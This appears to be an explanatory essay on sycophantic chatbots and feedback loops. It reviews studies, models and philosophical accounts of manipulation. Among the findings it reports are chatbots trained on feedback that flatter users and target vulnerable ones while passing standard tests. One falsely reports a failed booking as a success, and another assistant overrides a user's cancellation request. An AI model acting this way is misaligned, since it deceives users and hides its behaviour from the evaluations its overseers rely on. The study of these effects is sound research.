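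The opposite worry is that participants' opinions did not change, and they only gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues hid the purpose among questions on unrelated topics. They also had one group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. This group could have guessed the desired answer from the list, yet their opinions moved less than those of people who received live suggestions. The comparison is imperfect because suggestions that keep appearing may also make the purpose more obvious. Participants who were warned that the assistant was biased had some reason to show independence, but their opinions moved as far as those of participants who were not warned.

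The shifts could also be short-lived. All the writing experiments measured opinions soon after the task, so they don't show how long the changes lasted. The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues included an early baseline, but that only shows where people started. That uncertainty is a serious problem for the claim that loops enlarge errors, because if a shift fades completely before the next conversation, the next round has nothing to build on. It is less of a problem for the claim that people fail to notice influence, because influence should be easiest to recognise in the minutes after it happens. Someone who cannot identify the cause then is unlikely to do better weeks later.

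### Whether AI influence is harder to notice

People changed their minds without noticing long before anyone had an AI assistant. In Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*, the engineer Choi Kiyeong similarly finds it hardly surprising that AI can persuade people, since eloquent people do so easily. Choi is more interested in the finding that live suggestions had more effect than static text. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the work by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, likewise concludes that the extra information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. So the way AI delivers an argument can add to its effect. But suggestions differ from static text in several ways, including their timing and repetition, and a human co-author who kept finishing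 a writer's sentences might have the same effect.

To find out whether AI influence is harder to notice than human influence, researchers need to compare the two in the same people. The experiment with Amazon products allows a rough comparison, because participants saw both AI summaries and customers' reviews. Wang and colleagues compared participants' helpfulness rankings of the two with how far each had moved their ratings. Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary had the larger influence in about 27–28%. They underrated the AI summary in about 28% of cases and overrated it in about 5%.

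In the remaining two thirds of cases, the ranking agreed with the measured influence. Some of that success may come from a general belief, often correct, that human reviews are more useful. Nisbett and Wilson think people usually rely on general beliefs like this to answer such questions. But within a single product, participants also tended to rank a source higher when it had moved them more, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.25, so they had some sense of what had influenced them. The correlations were about as strong for AI summaries as for reviews. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

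A reinforcing loop may also make influence harder to notice because it can bring a person's opinion closer to the system's, and people seem less likely to notice a slant they agree with. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the people who disagreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were slanted, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it. The experiment compared different people, so it does not show that anyone lost the ability to notice the slant.

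## Whether a perfectly rational user would notice

Someone who cannot recall how their view changed might still notice a loop by looking at the replies. If a chatbot agrees with whatever its user says, that agreement is a reason for doubt. People in the writing experiments rarely drew that conclusion, but they had unreliable memories and may have been protecting their pride. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) removed those weaknesses in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* by simulating a user who weighs every reply exactly as probability theory requires. They tested whether a sycophantic chatbot could still convince this user of something false.

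### The model

The user wants to know which of two answers is right, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts that bear on the question.
3. The bot decides what to tell her.
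4. She updates her belief and starts the next round from there.

The third step depends on the sycophancy rate, π. With probability π, the bot gives whichever reply will most increase her belief in the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it is impartial, meaning it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully. The bot is not given the right answer and is not designed to lead her to either answer.

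The user updates by Bayes' rule:

new belief in an answer ∝ old belief × probability of this reply if that answer is true

To work out the last term, she needs some idea of how the bot picks its replies. An unsuspecting user assumes that π is zero. An informed user knows how a sycophantic bot works but not how sycophantic hers is. She first treats every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then estimates π and the answer together.

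In the simulations, the user begins undecided, and each fact favours the truth with probability 0.6. Chandra and colleagues call a conversation a catastrophic spiral if she becomes 99% confident in the false answer within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π.

### Misleading someone with true statements

A bot can mislead even if it never invents anything. The figures in this example follow from the paper's settings, although Chandra and colleagues do not report them.

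Suppose the bot always picks a fact that supports the view the user voices, whenever it has one. If she voices the false view, the bot can support it unless both of its facts favour the truth, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. She therefore hears support for the false view 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial bot. If she voices the true view, she hears support for it 84% of the time instead of 60%.

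An unsuspecting user takes each fact for a random pick, so it multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. One misleading fact lowers her belief in the truth from 50% to 40%, and a second lowers it to 31%. If her belief in the truth is p, the next fact favours the truth with probability

0.84p + 0.36(1 − p) = 0.36 + 0.48p

This is less than half when p is below about 0.29. On average, she drifts towards the truth when p is above that point and towards the falsehood when it is below, and the drift towards the falsehood gets stronger as p falls. If she starts undecided, p falls below that point once she has heard three more misleading facts than accurate ones, and she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood when the difference is 12.

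About 15% of unsuspecting users would eventually get that far, compared with 0.8% of those with an impartial bot. The risk depends heavily on what the user believes at the start. It is about 42% for someone whose belief in the truth starts at 31%, and below 0.1% for someone who starts at 88%. The man who half suspects his colleague is in the range where selection matters most. If he checked each of the bot's statements, he would find that they were all true.

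### Four kinds of conversation

Chandra and colleagues paired each kind of user with two kinds of bot, one that could invent facts and one that could only choose from true ones. The baseline in each case is the spiral rate with a bot that is always impartial.

| User | Bot | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuspecting | Can invent | Rise with π, reaching 50% at π = 1; above baseline even at π = 0.1 |
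| Unsuspecting | Facts only | Fewer, but still rise with π; above baseline even at π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Can invent | Around 1% or less; above baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, declining from 0.6 |
| Informed | Facts only | Around 1% or less; above baseline from π = 0.2 upwards |

Another bot in the study invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. Unsuspecting users spiralled less often with this bot than with the sycophantic one at every rate above zero, so the sycophantic bot's agreement with users did harm beyond that of invented facts.

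On average, informed users worked out how sycophantic their bot was. When π was high, they discounted its replies and stayed near even odds, so they avoided the false belief but learned little about the question. Moderately sycophantic bots were more dangerous because they gave enough honest replies to keep some of the user's trust. Among informed users, the bot that only selected facts caused more spirals than the one that invented them. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selection leaves less statistical evidence.

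A calculation with the same settings supports this. A bot may agree with a user to please her or because she is right. If she is right, an impartial bot agrees with her 60% of the time. If she is wrong and keeps voicing the false view, an inventing bot also agrees 60% of the time when π is one third, and a selecting bot does so when π is five sixths. At those values of π, she hears agreement exactly as often as she would from an impartial bot if she were right, so she cannot tell the two situations apart, however carefully she reasons about the replies.

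As π rises above one third, the inventing bot soon agrees suspiciously often. The selecting bot can't agree that often because it runs out of suitable facts. Even at π = 1, it agrees with the false view only 64% of the time, and a user would need many hundreds of replies to tell that from 60%.

The user can do much better by voicing both views. With an impartial bot, her two rates of agreement add up to 100%, whichever answer is true. With a bot that always selects, they add up to 148%, and about two dozen questions, half from each side, would usually reveal the difference. But as she becomes convinced, she voices the other view less and less, so she gradually stops receiving the replies that would expose the bot. This supports the argument's stronger claim, that a loop weakens an ability to notice it, even in a user who forgets nothing and isn't vain. In this case, though, she can recover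 the ability by deliberately arguing the other side.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) recommends a test of this kind. The user starts several conversations from an undecided position, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others, and checks whether the bot's evidence shifts to match her leaning. The man could open a new chat and say that a colleague probably just forgot to invite him. He would have to switch off the chatbot's memory first, or the new conversation might start from the old suspicion.

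### The prosecutor and the judge

Someone who knows a bot's strategy can still fall for it, which Chandra and colleagues compare to a result in economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without more evidence the judge would acquit everyone. The prosecutor designs an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. It returns "guilty" for 60% of defendants and is right about half of them, which is just enough for the judge to convict all of that 60%. The judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, but convicting is still reasonable given her evidence.

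The judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all defendants, stays at 30%. Nobody can shift the average belief of a person who correctly understands where the evidence comes from, but the prosecutor can change how that belief is spread across cases. The judge also still decides 30% of cases wrongly, but now by convicting innocent defendants instead of acquitting guilty ones.

The comparison with the prosecutor is loose in two respects. The prosecutor must report whatever the investigation finds, while the bot can withhold a fact after seeing it. The prosecutor also wants a particular verdict, whereas the bot agrees with whatever the user says.

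Chandra and colleagues use the comparison to explain why informed users remain vulnerable, but the fixed average also limits how vulnerable they can be. When a user who reasons correctly becomes 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most one time in 100. If both answers start out equally likely, a bot can therefore make her 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99. This limit applies to the average over all the sycophancy rates she thought possible, so a particular bot can exceed it.

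The high spiral rates all occur with the unsuspecting user, who reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the bot. Even an ideal reasoner can spiral, as the paper's title says, but one who also understands the bot rarely does. Chandra and colleagues reply that a very small increase in risk can still affect many people when a billion use chatbots. That is a fair point about scale, although the model's percentages are not estimates of how often real users spiral.

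### Adding an independent source

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how robust people can be. However, this holds only for people who, like this user, start undecided and have no source except the bot. A stubborn person who ignored every reply would reason worse than the ideal user but would never spiral. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* also cautions that a yes-or-no question and an idealised user are far from real conditions.

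Suppose, with the same settings, that the unsuspecting user also comes across a fact from an independent source in every round. This fact favours the truth 60% of the time, so it is as weak as the bot's facts. With a bot that always selects, the point below which she drifts towards the falsehood falls from 0.29 to about 0.08, and the share of users who eventually reach 99% confidence in the falsehood falls from 15% to about 6%. If the source is right 62% of the time, she drifts towards the truth on average from any starting belief. A source that is right 80% of the time has the same effect if she consults it every seventh round.

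The outside source does not need to be very good, but the user has to keep consulting it and give it the weight it deserves, and someone who has started to dismiss other people's opinions does neither.

The model's other simplifications include one that makes it easier for a bot to mislead people by selecting facts, and one that makes it harder. Using weak facts makes it easier. If each fact favoured the truth more than about 71% of the time, a bot choosing between two facts could not make anyone drift towards the falsehood on average. Limiting the bot to two facts makes it harder, since real chatbots have far more to draw on. Even if facts favour the truth 80% of the time, a bot that can choose from four can cause this drift.

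The model also keeps the bot's sycophancy rate fixed throughout the conversation. In Gallacher's extension, as summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, the rate varies with the user's satisfaction, and spirals develop faster. This could also make detection harder, because an informed user who correctly judged the bot to be fairly honest in the first few rounds would later be relying on an outdated estimate.

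In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh and colleagues treat belief as a quantity that the user's scepticism pulls towards the middle. The bot's echo, multiplied by the user's liking for flattery, pushes it outwards. When this push exceeds a critical strength, the middle position becomes unstable and the user settles into one of two firm beliefs. Strong, reliable evidence can reverse this, but less easily when the bot picks facts to match the user's view, because the evidence then adds to the push.

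Other people help only if they are not in the same position. *Teacher Knows It Best*, a follow-up by Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), simulates networks in which everyone has a sycophantic bot and is also drawn towards their neighbours' opinions. Without better-informed members, people in the network stay deluded because their neighbours share the error. A few well-connected "teachers" can correct them. In the simulations, these teachers are completely immune to everyone else's opinions, so the result depends on such people existing and on others continuing to listen to them.

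### Tests with people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way and then tested it. They consider a bot that draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user has just stated. A rational user who treats these examples as independent evidence becomes more confident in her hypothesis. But across many such users, the share who favour each hypothesis stays the same on average, so as a group they get no closer to the truth.

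In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people begin with a narrower guess, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated their hypothesis, rated their confidence and received another example from a chatbot. One version of the chatbot gave examples that fitted both the rule and the participant's hypothesis, such as 8-10-12. With this version, confidence rose by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, but only 8.4% of participants found the rule. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, confidence rose by 5.4 points and 5.9% found it.

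Among participants given random examples of the rule, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people dropped out of this group before giving a final rating, but the gap would remain large even if all of them had failed to find the rule. When the chatbot deliberately gave examples that contradicted the participant's hypothesis, 14.1% found the rule, which was not significantly more than with the confirming version. Random examples therefore worked better than contradicting ones. The task was abstract and participants had no stake in the answer, so people may behave differently with beliefs they care about.

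Restricting a chatbot to the truth helps people only partly, much as the model suggests. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue for it. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale with standard GPT-4o, and by 4.55 points when the chatbot was told to use only accurate arguments. Some of the remaining effect may come from errors, since 5.9% of the restricted chatbot's checkable claims were still false. The restriction also made the chatbot less likely to argue for the theory at all, and in some conversations it ended up arguing against it. The study also tested a chatbot instructed to persuade people, rather than one that merely agrees with them.

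Participants did not seem to detect the slant. In the first two of the four experiments, neither of which used the accuracy instruction, they rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as no more biased than one that argued against them, and they found its arguments stronger. But a second conversation, in which a chatbot rebutted the false claims, lowered belief to below its starting level. This kind of rebuttal works by correcting false claims, so there is little for it to correct when a chatbot only selects true ones.

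The simulations predict that strong sycophancy is easier to detect. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives some support, since raters who were asked about sycophancy gave higher scores to models that researchers had prompted to be highly sycophantic. Users who are busy with a task seem to notice less. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and half said they had noticed no difference. Others attributed the differences to the task or to how they had worded their requests.

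It is uncertain how sycophantic real chatbots are on the model's scale. Chandra and colleagues put π at 50–70%, based on measurements by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that the Fanous study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7%. If a bot can invent facts, informed users spiral more often than baseline at the lower figure, and they begin to detect the sycophancy near the higher one.

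People also react to agreement differently from the ideal user, who trusts a bot less once she works out that it is sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more confidence in the ability and integrity of a sycophantic model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain gave people one of four versions of a chatbot to discuss policy questions or get feedback on their emails. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the most sycophantic version was accurate 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 81.9% for one told to put accuracy first. Participants rated the most sycophantic version about as respectful, trustworthy and satisfying as the default.

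With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed small differences. The policy questions also had no agreed answers, so participants had few chances to catch the sycophantic version in an obvious mistake. They did find the accurate version less respectful and satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. Those who discussed policy with it were also more likely than those who used the default to become less confident in their opinions. Users who choose a chatbot by how trustworthy it seems may well reject the one that would have made them doubt their opinions.

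## Whether influence that nobody intended is manipulation

If users prefer chatbots that agree with them, a company that follows their preferences can end up with a chatbot that flatters them, without anyone deciding to build one. Whether such a chatbot manipulates people depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about whether it has to be intended and whether it has to be hidden from its target. The second question affects the argument that loops hide themselves. If manipulation is only often hidden, a loop could manipulate someone who sees what is going on, but if it is hidden by definition, nobody can call a loop manipulative without first showing that people fail to notice it.

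### Three cases

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking what was affecting them. The weaknesses may be common biases, such as following the crowd, or one person's fears and hopes. Persuasion and coercion differ from manipulation because both work openly, persuasion by offering reasons and coercion by removing options. Lying is one kind of manipulation, but a manipulator can also exploit guilt or desire without creating a false belief.

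Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* drops the requirement that the influence be hidden and defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows them any reasons they have to do so. By this definition, a parent who gets a child to eat vegetables by turning the meal into a game is manipulating the child, even if the parent knows that vegetables are healthy. Klenk thinks such manipulation is often permissible. He later replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because, he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care.

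Both accounts apply only when someone wants an effect. Susser and colleagues require an intention to influence covertly, while Klenk requires only an aim. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* starts from the broader category of non-accidental influence. An account built on that category could cover flattery that training strengthened because of its effect on users, even if nobody wanted that effect.

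The accounts differ on whether manipulation includes the influence of a salesman who flatters a buyer, a chatbot that flatters because its developer trained it on approval, or a friend whose company slowly changes one's views.

| What makes influence manipulative | Salesman | Chatbot | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional, hidden and exploiting a weakness (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, unless the buyer sees through it | No, unless someone at the company intends it | No |
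| Indifferent to whether it shows reasons (Klenk) | Yes, even if the buyer sees through it | Yes, if the company wants approval and does not care how replies earn it | No, if the friend is not trying to change anyone |
| Not accidental, with no intent needed | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

To apply Klenk's account to technology, one can ask whether the designers would have chosen a feature even if it gave users no reasons. A chatbot trained only on ratings would fail this test, because a pleasing reply would score equally well with or without good reasons behind it. Much ordinary selling would fail it too, which Klenk accepts because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. Calling a chatbot manipulative in his sense is therefore a weaker criticism than it sounds.

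### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser and colleagues argue that people can usually understand the influences on them and allow for those influences when they make decisions, which is why they do not constantly feel manipulated. On this view, someone who discovers an attempt to steer them can take it into account. The experiments with writing assistants cast doubt on this, since warning people about the assistant's bias did not reduce its effect.

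Klenk gives examples of manipulation that is not hidden. A father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her how sick with fear her parents will be, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. A marketing expert sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. Although she knows exactly why she is seeing them, she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

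Klenk also argues that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a salesman stops manipulating as soon as the buyer sees through him, even though he has done nothing differently. The buyer would then be partly responsible for whether manipulation took place. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, because they distinguish attempted from successful manipulation and could say that the salesman tried and failed. That answer does not cover the father or the advertisers, who hide nothing.

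I find Klenk's examples convincing, so I treat manipulation as often hidden, but not by definition. This is compatible with the argument about feedback loops, which depends only on people failing to notice the influence. But then calling the influence manipulation doesn't show that people fail to notice it, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments, such as those with writing assistants.

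It also has to specify what people fail to notice. A user may know that chatbots flatter people without realising that the flattery affects them. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) quotes the linguist Dan Jurafsky, who says that users know about the flattery but don't realise it makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. This resembles the bias blind spot, where people accept that an influence exists but think it affects other people rather than themselves.

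Hidden influence can change what people do. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that override a user's current instruction because of what they have inferred from earlier conversations, which is almost the opposite of sycophancy. In an experiment with 360 people, some assistants openly resisted a request to cancel something, while others wrote a letter that suspended it instead. Fewer people completed the task when the assistant resisted openly, but the letters they sent did what they had asked for. When the assistant substituted its own letter, 75% of people sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. The others who sent it may have noticed the change and accepted it.

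### How approval turns into flattery

A chatbot can learn to flatter without anyone planning it. In a common method, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a second program, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose agreeable answers, the preference model gives those answers higher scores.

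Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. They used GPT-4 to label the answers on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were, and calculated which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

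Training can exaggerate a slight preference, as it did when Glickman and Sharot trained a network on slightly biased labels. If the score slightly favours agreement, a chatbot that only maximises the score would always give the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers. In practice, answers also differ in other ways that affect the score. When Sharma and colleagues used the preference model for Claude 2 to select answers or train a model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

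Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants, and all were sycophantic in several ways. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower Llama 2's accuracy by as much as 27%. These results are for models that companies have long since replaced.

Newer evidence suggests that the effect depends on who does the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more validating of two answers than the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3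 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are users comparing replies in an open setting, so they may be rewarding the answer they like. The datasets also contain different questions, which could explain part of the gap between them.

The best-known failure of this kind began in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI, a new reward based on users' ratings combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it, which counted in favour of releasing it, though some of that approval may have been for the flattery. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began to reverse the update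 three days later.

### Flattery for those who reward it

Training on approval can also produce a chatbot that treats some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The chatbot had received safety training and gave good advice at first, but within a few rounds of training on the ratings it was encouraging the users.

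The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them, and encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from before training. Comparing notes may therefore fail to reveal a loop, because a friend who put the same question to the same chatbot could get a sensible answer.

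In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user and the booking system failed. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the chatbot started talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

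This result suggests how training can make unintended influence harder to notice, even if nobody tries to hide it. A filter removes the influence it can detect, and users may do the same when they rate an obvious lie poorly. Influence that neither detects can remain and earn approval.

When Williams and colleagues had the therapy chatbot reason in writing before it replied, it usually justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and it often expressed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own good. If that reasoning drove its replies, the chatbot itself might meet the requirement of intent. But such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so the researchers do not draw that conclusion.

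Their experiments had no real users, and some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. Most of the trained behaviour appeared in conversations of only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The experiments therefore showed that a model can learn to exploit what users already reward, but gave less evidence that it would use a long conversation to change what they reward.

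### When approval itself can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why a system might have an incentive to change people over a longer period. In their example, an assistant can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also turns him into someone who likes them, and each later exposure scores 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total over H rounds is

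−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

From three rounds onward, the total is positive and the highest-scoring strategy is to show Bob conspiracy theories every time. In the calculation, changing Bob's taste is one more way to raise the score. Nobody has to want him to believe in conspiracies, and by the end he would sincerely say that he is satisfied.

One alternative is to judge the system's behaviour by the preferences Bob had at the start. This protects him if he begins as a sceptic, but if he already believes conspiracy theories, then by this standard the system should keep supplying them and never help him to change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either risked unwanted influence or was so restrictive that the system would often do nothing.

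Real developers may never optimise over a long enough period for such a strategy to work. An approval-based loop can still form over shorter periods if flattery makes people approve of flattery more. Experiments with simulated users cannot show whether flattery has this effect, because researchers decide how those users react.

### What affirmation does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues published the final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. That figure appears to be a difference in percentage points across two sets of questions combined. On 3,027 requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people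 ask whether they were in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time and people never did.

People never affirmed the user's action in these posts because the researchers had selected posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On those posts the models could only match people or be more lenient. The researchers report that the result holds when paid online workers make the judgements. The rate for advice requests also leaves out replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the user's action, which were more than two thirds of a typical model's replies. In a third set, made up of statements describing harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed 47%.

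The affirmation was often indirect. In an example from Stanford, a user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

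After the live conversations, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the disapproving one. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving ones.

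The study had no neutral chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from criticism. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified. The findings do show that people prefer and trust the version that takes their side, which an approval-based loop would require. But each participant had only one conversation, and nobody retrained a model on their ratings.

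Participants often called the affirming chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", about as often as other participants said this of the disapproving one. Stanford takes this as a sign that users could not tell when a chatbot was being overly agreeable. That is plausible, but the researchers had instructed both versions to take a side, so neither was objective. A stronger test would compare the affirming chatbot with one that weighed both sides. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, affirmation had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

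### How sycophantic current models are

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, on models that included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so these figures do not give a rate for models in late 2026. *When the market asks no price* cites another benchmark, ELEPHANT, in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. Researchers using this test do not need to decide who is right, because a model that agrees with each side in turn is probably following the user.

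The most recent of these measurements, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in October 2026, shows that the problem persists and depends on context. Besides the effect of a matching user profile, they found that an earlier conversation full of personal details increased inappropriate agreement, even when that conversation came from a different person. Long analytical text without such details slightly reduced it. A single rate would therefore be misleading even for one model. The figures also measure different behaviors, such as siding with someone in a dispute and giving up a correct answer under pressure.

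### Whether a friend is any different

A natural objection is that all company shapes people. Friends flatter each other, people tend to choose friends who agree with them, and hardly anyone would call a friendship manipulative because it changed someone's politics over ten years. Carroll and colleagues' example lends the objection some support. If the assistant had instead introduced Bob to a sport he disliked at first and later loved, the numbers could be identical, but many people would call the influence welcome. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, similarly argue that empirical testing is needed to show that manipulative technology makes people less autonomous.

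Friends, like chatbots, can influence us without our noticing. The students in the busing experiment, for example, did not notice how other people had changed their minds. Flattery also doesn't seem to work better when it comes from a machine. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI system had. People trusted the "human" replies more, but the label did not significantly change how much the replies affected their judgement of the dispute.

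The clearer difference between a friend and the chatbot is where their replies come from. If the man who suspects his colleague talks to a friend at work, her opinion depends partly on her own dealings with that colleague, which his suspicion does not change. She may also tell him something unwelcome because she cares how things turn out for him. Training on immediate approval penalises an unwelcome reply and cannot take into account a friendship that the reply saves six months later. A friend who knows only his version of events and always agrees with him would be no safer than the chatbot.

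One person's friends have different biases, which may partly cancel out, while millions of people may use the same model with the same bias. But the company that runs the model can measure that bias and correct it for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and nobody can do that for a circle of friends.

That ability also weakens the excuse that nobody intended the influence. Suppose a company learns that its chatbot flatters people into worse decisions but leaves it unchanged because users like it. Susser and colleagues might not call this manipulation, because the company could foresee the effect without intending it. On Klenk's account, it would be manipulation, because the company wants users' approval and does not care whether its chatbot gives them good reasons. Laws against manipulative systems also have to choose between these two standards.

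## Feeling in control and being in control

A user might not feel an influence that nobody intended, even if he hopes he would. If the man who suspects his colleague asked himself whether the chatbot was pushing him, he would probably say no, because it answers what he asks, he can close the window whenever he likes, and the message it drafted to the colleague is the one he wanted to send.

He is relying on perceived agency, a person's sense that they are in control and are the author of their thoughts and actions. Psychologists call this the sense of agency and have mostly studied it with simple movements, such as pressing a key, so applying their findings to opinions that form over weeks takes some extrapolation.

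### Where the feeling comes from

According to the comparator account, the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares the prediction with what happens. When the two match, the person feels that they caused the result, but the feeling weakens when there is a mismatch, such as a cursor lagging behind the mouse.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought people infer from circumstantial evidence whether they caused an act. As Nahmias (2005) summarises the theory, people feel that a thought caused an act if the thought came immediately before the act, fitted it, and no other cause seemed likely. Wegner and Wheatley found in *Apparent Mental Causation* that people who thought about an action just before it happened could come to believe they had intended it, even though they had no choice about performing it. In another of Wegner's experiments, participants stood still in front of a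 mirror while a helper behind them moved arms that looked in the mirror like the participants' own. Those who heard each movement announced in advance reported some control over the arms.

Both processes can go wrong when a system supplies what the user was about to want. Comparing a prediction with a result detects only mismatches, so it can't flag a reply that fits the user's expectations, whatever produced it. Users also rarely predict a chatbot's reply word for word, and many different replies can fit a vague expectation.

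On Wegner's account, the chatbot is an obvious rival cause, which may protect the man while he is reading its reply. But suppose that the next morning he sees two colleagues leave for lunch and thinks that this, too, was arranged to exclude him. The thought fits what he does next, and no chatbot is present for him to see as a partial cause.

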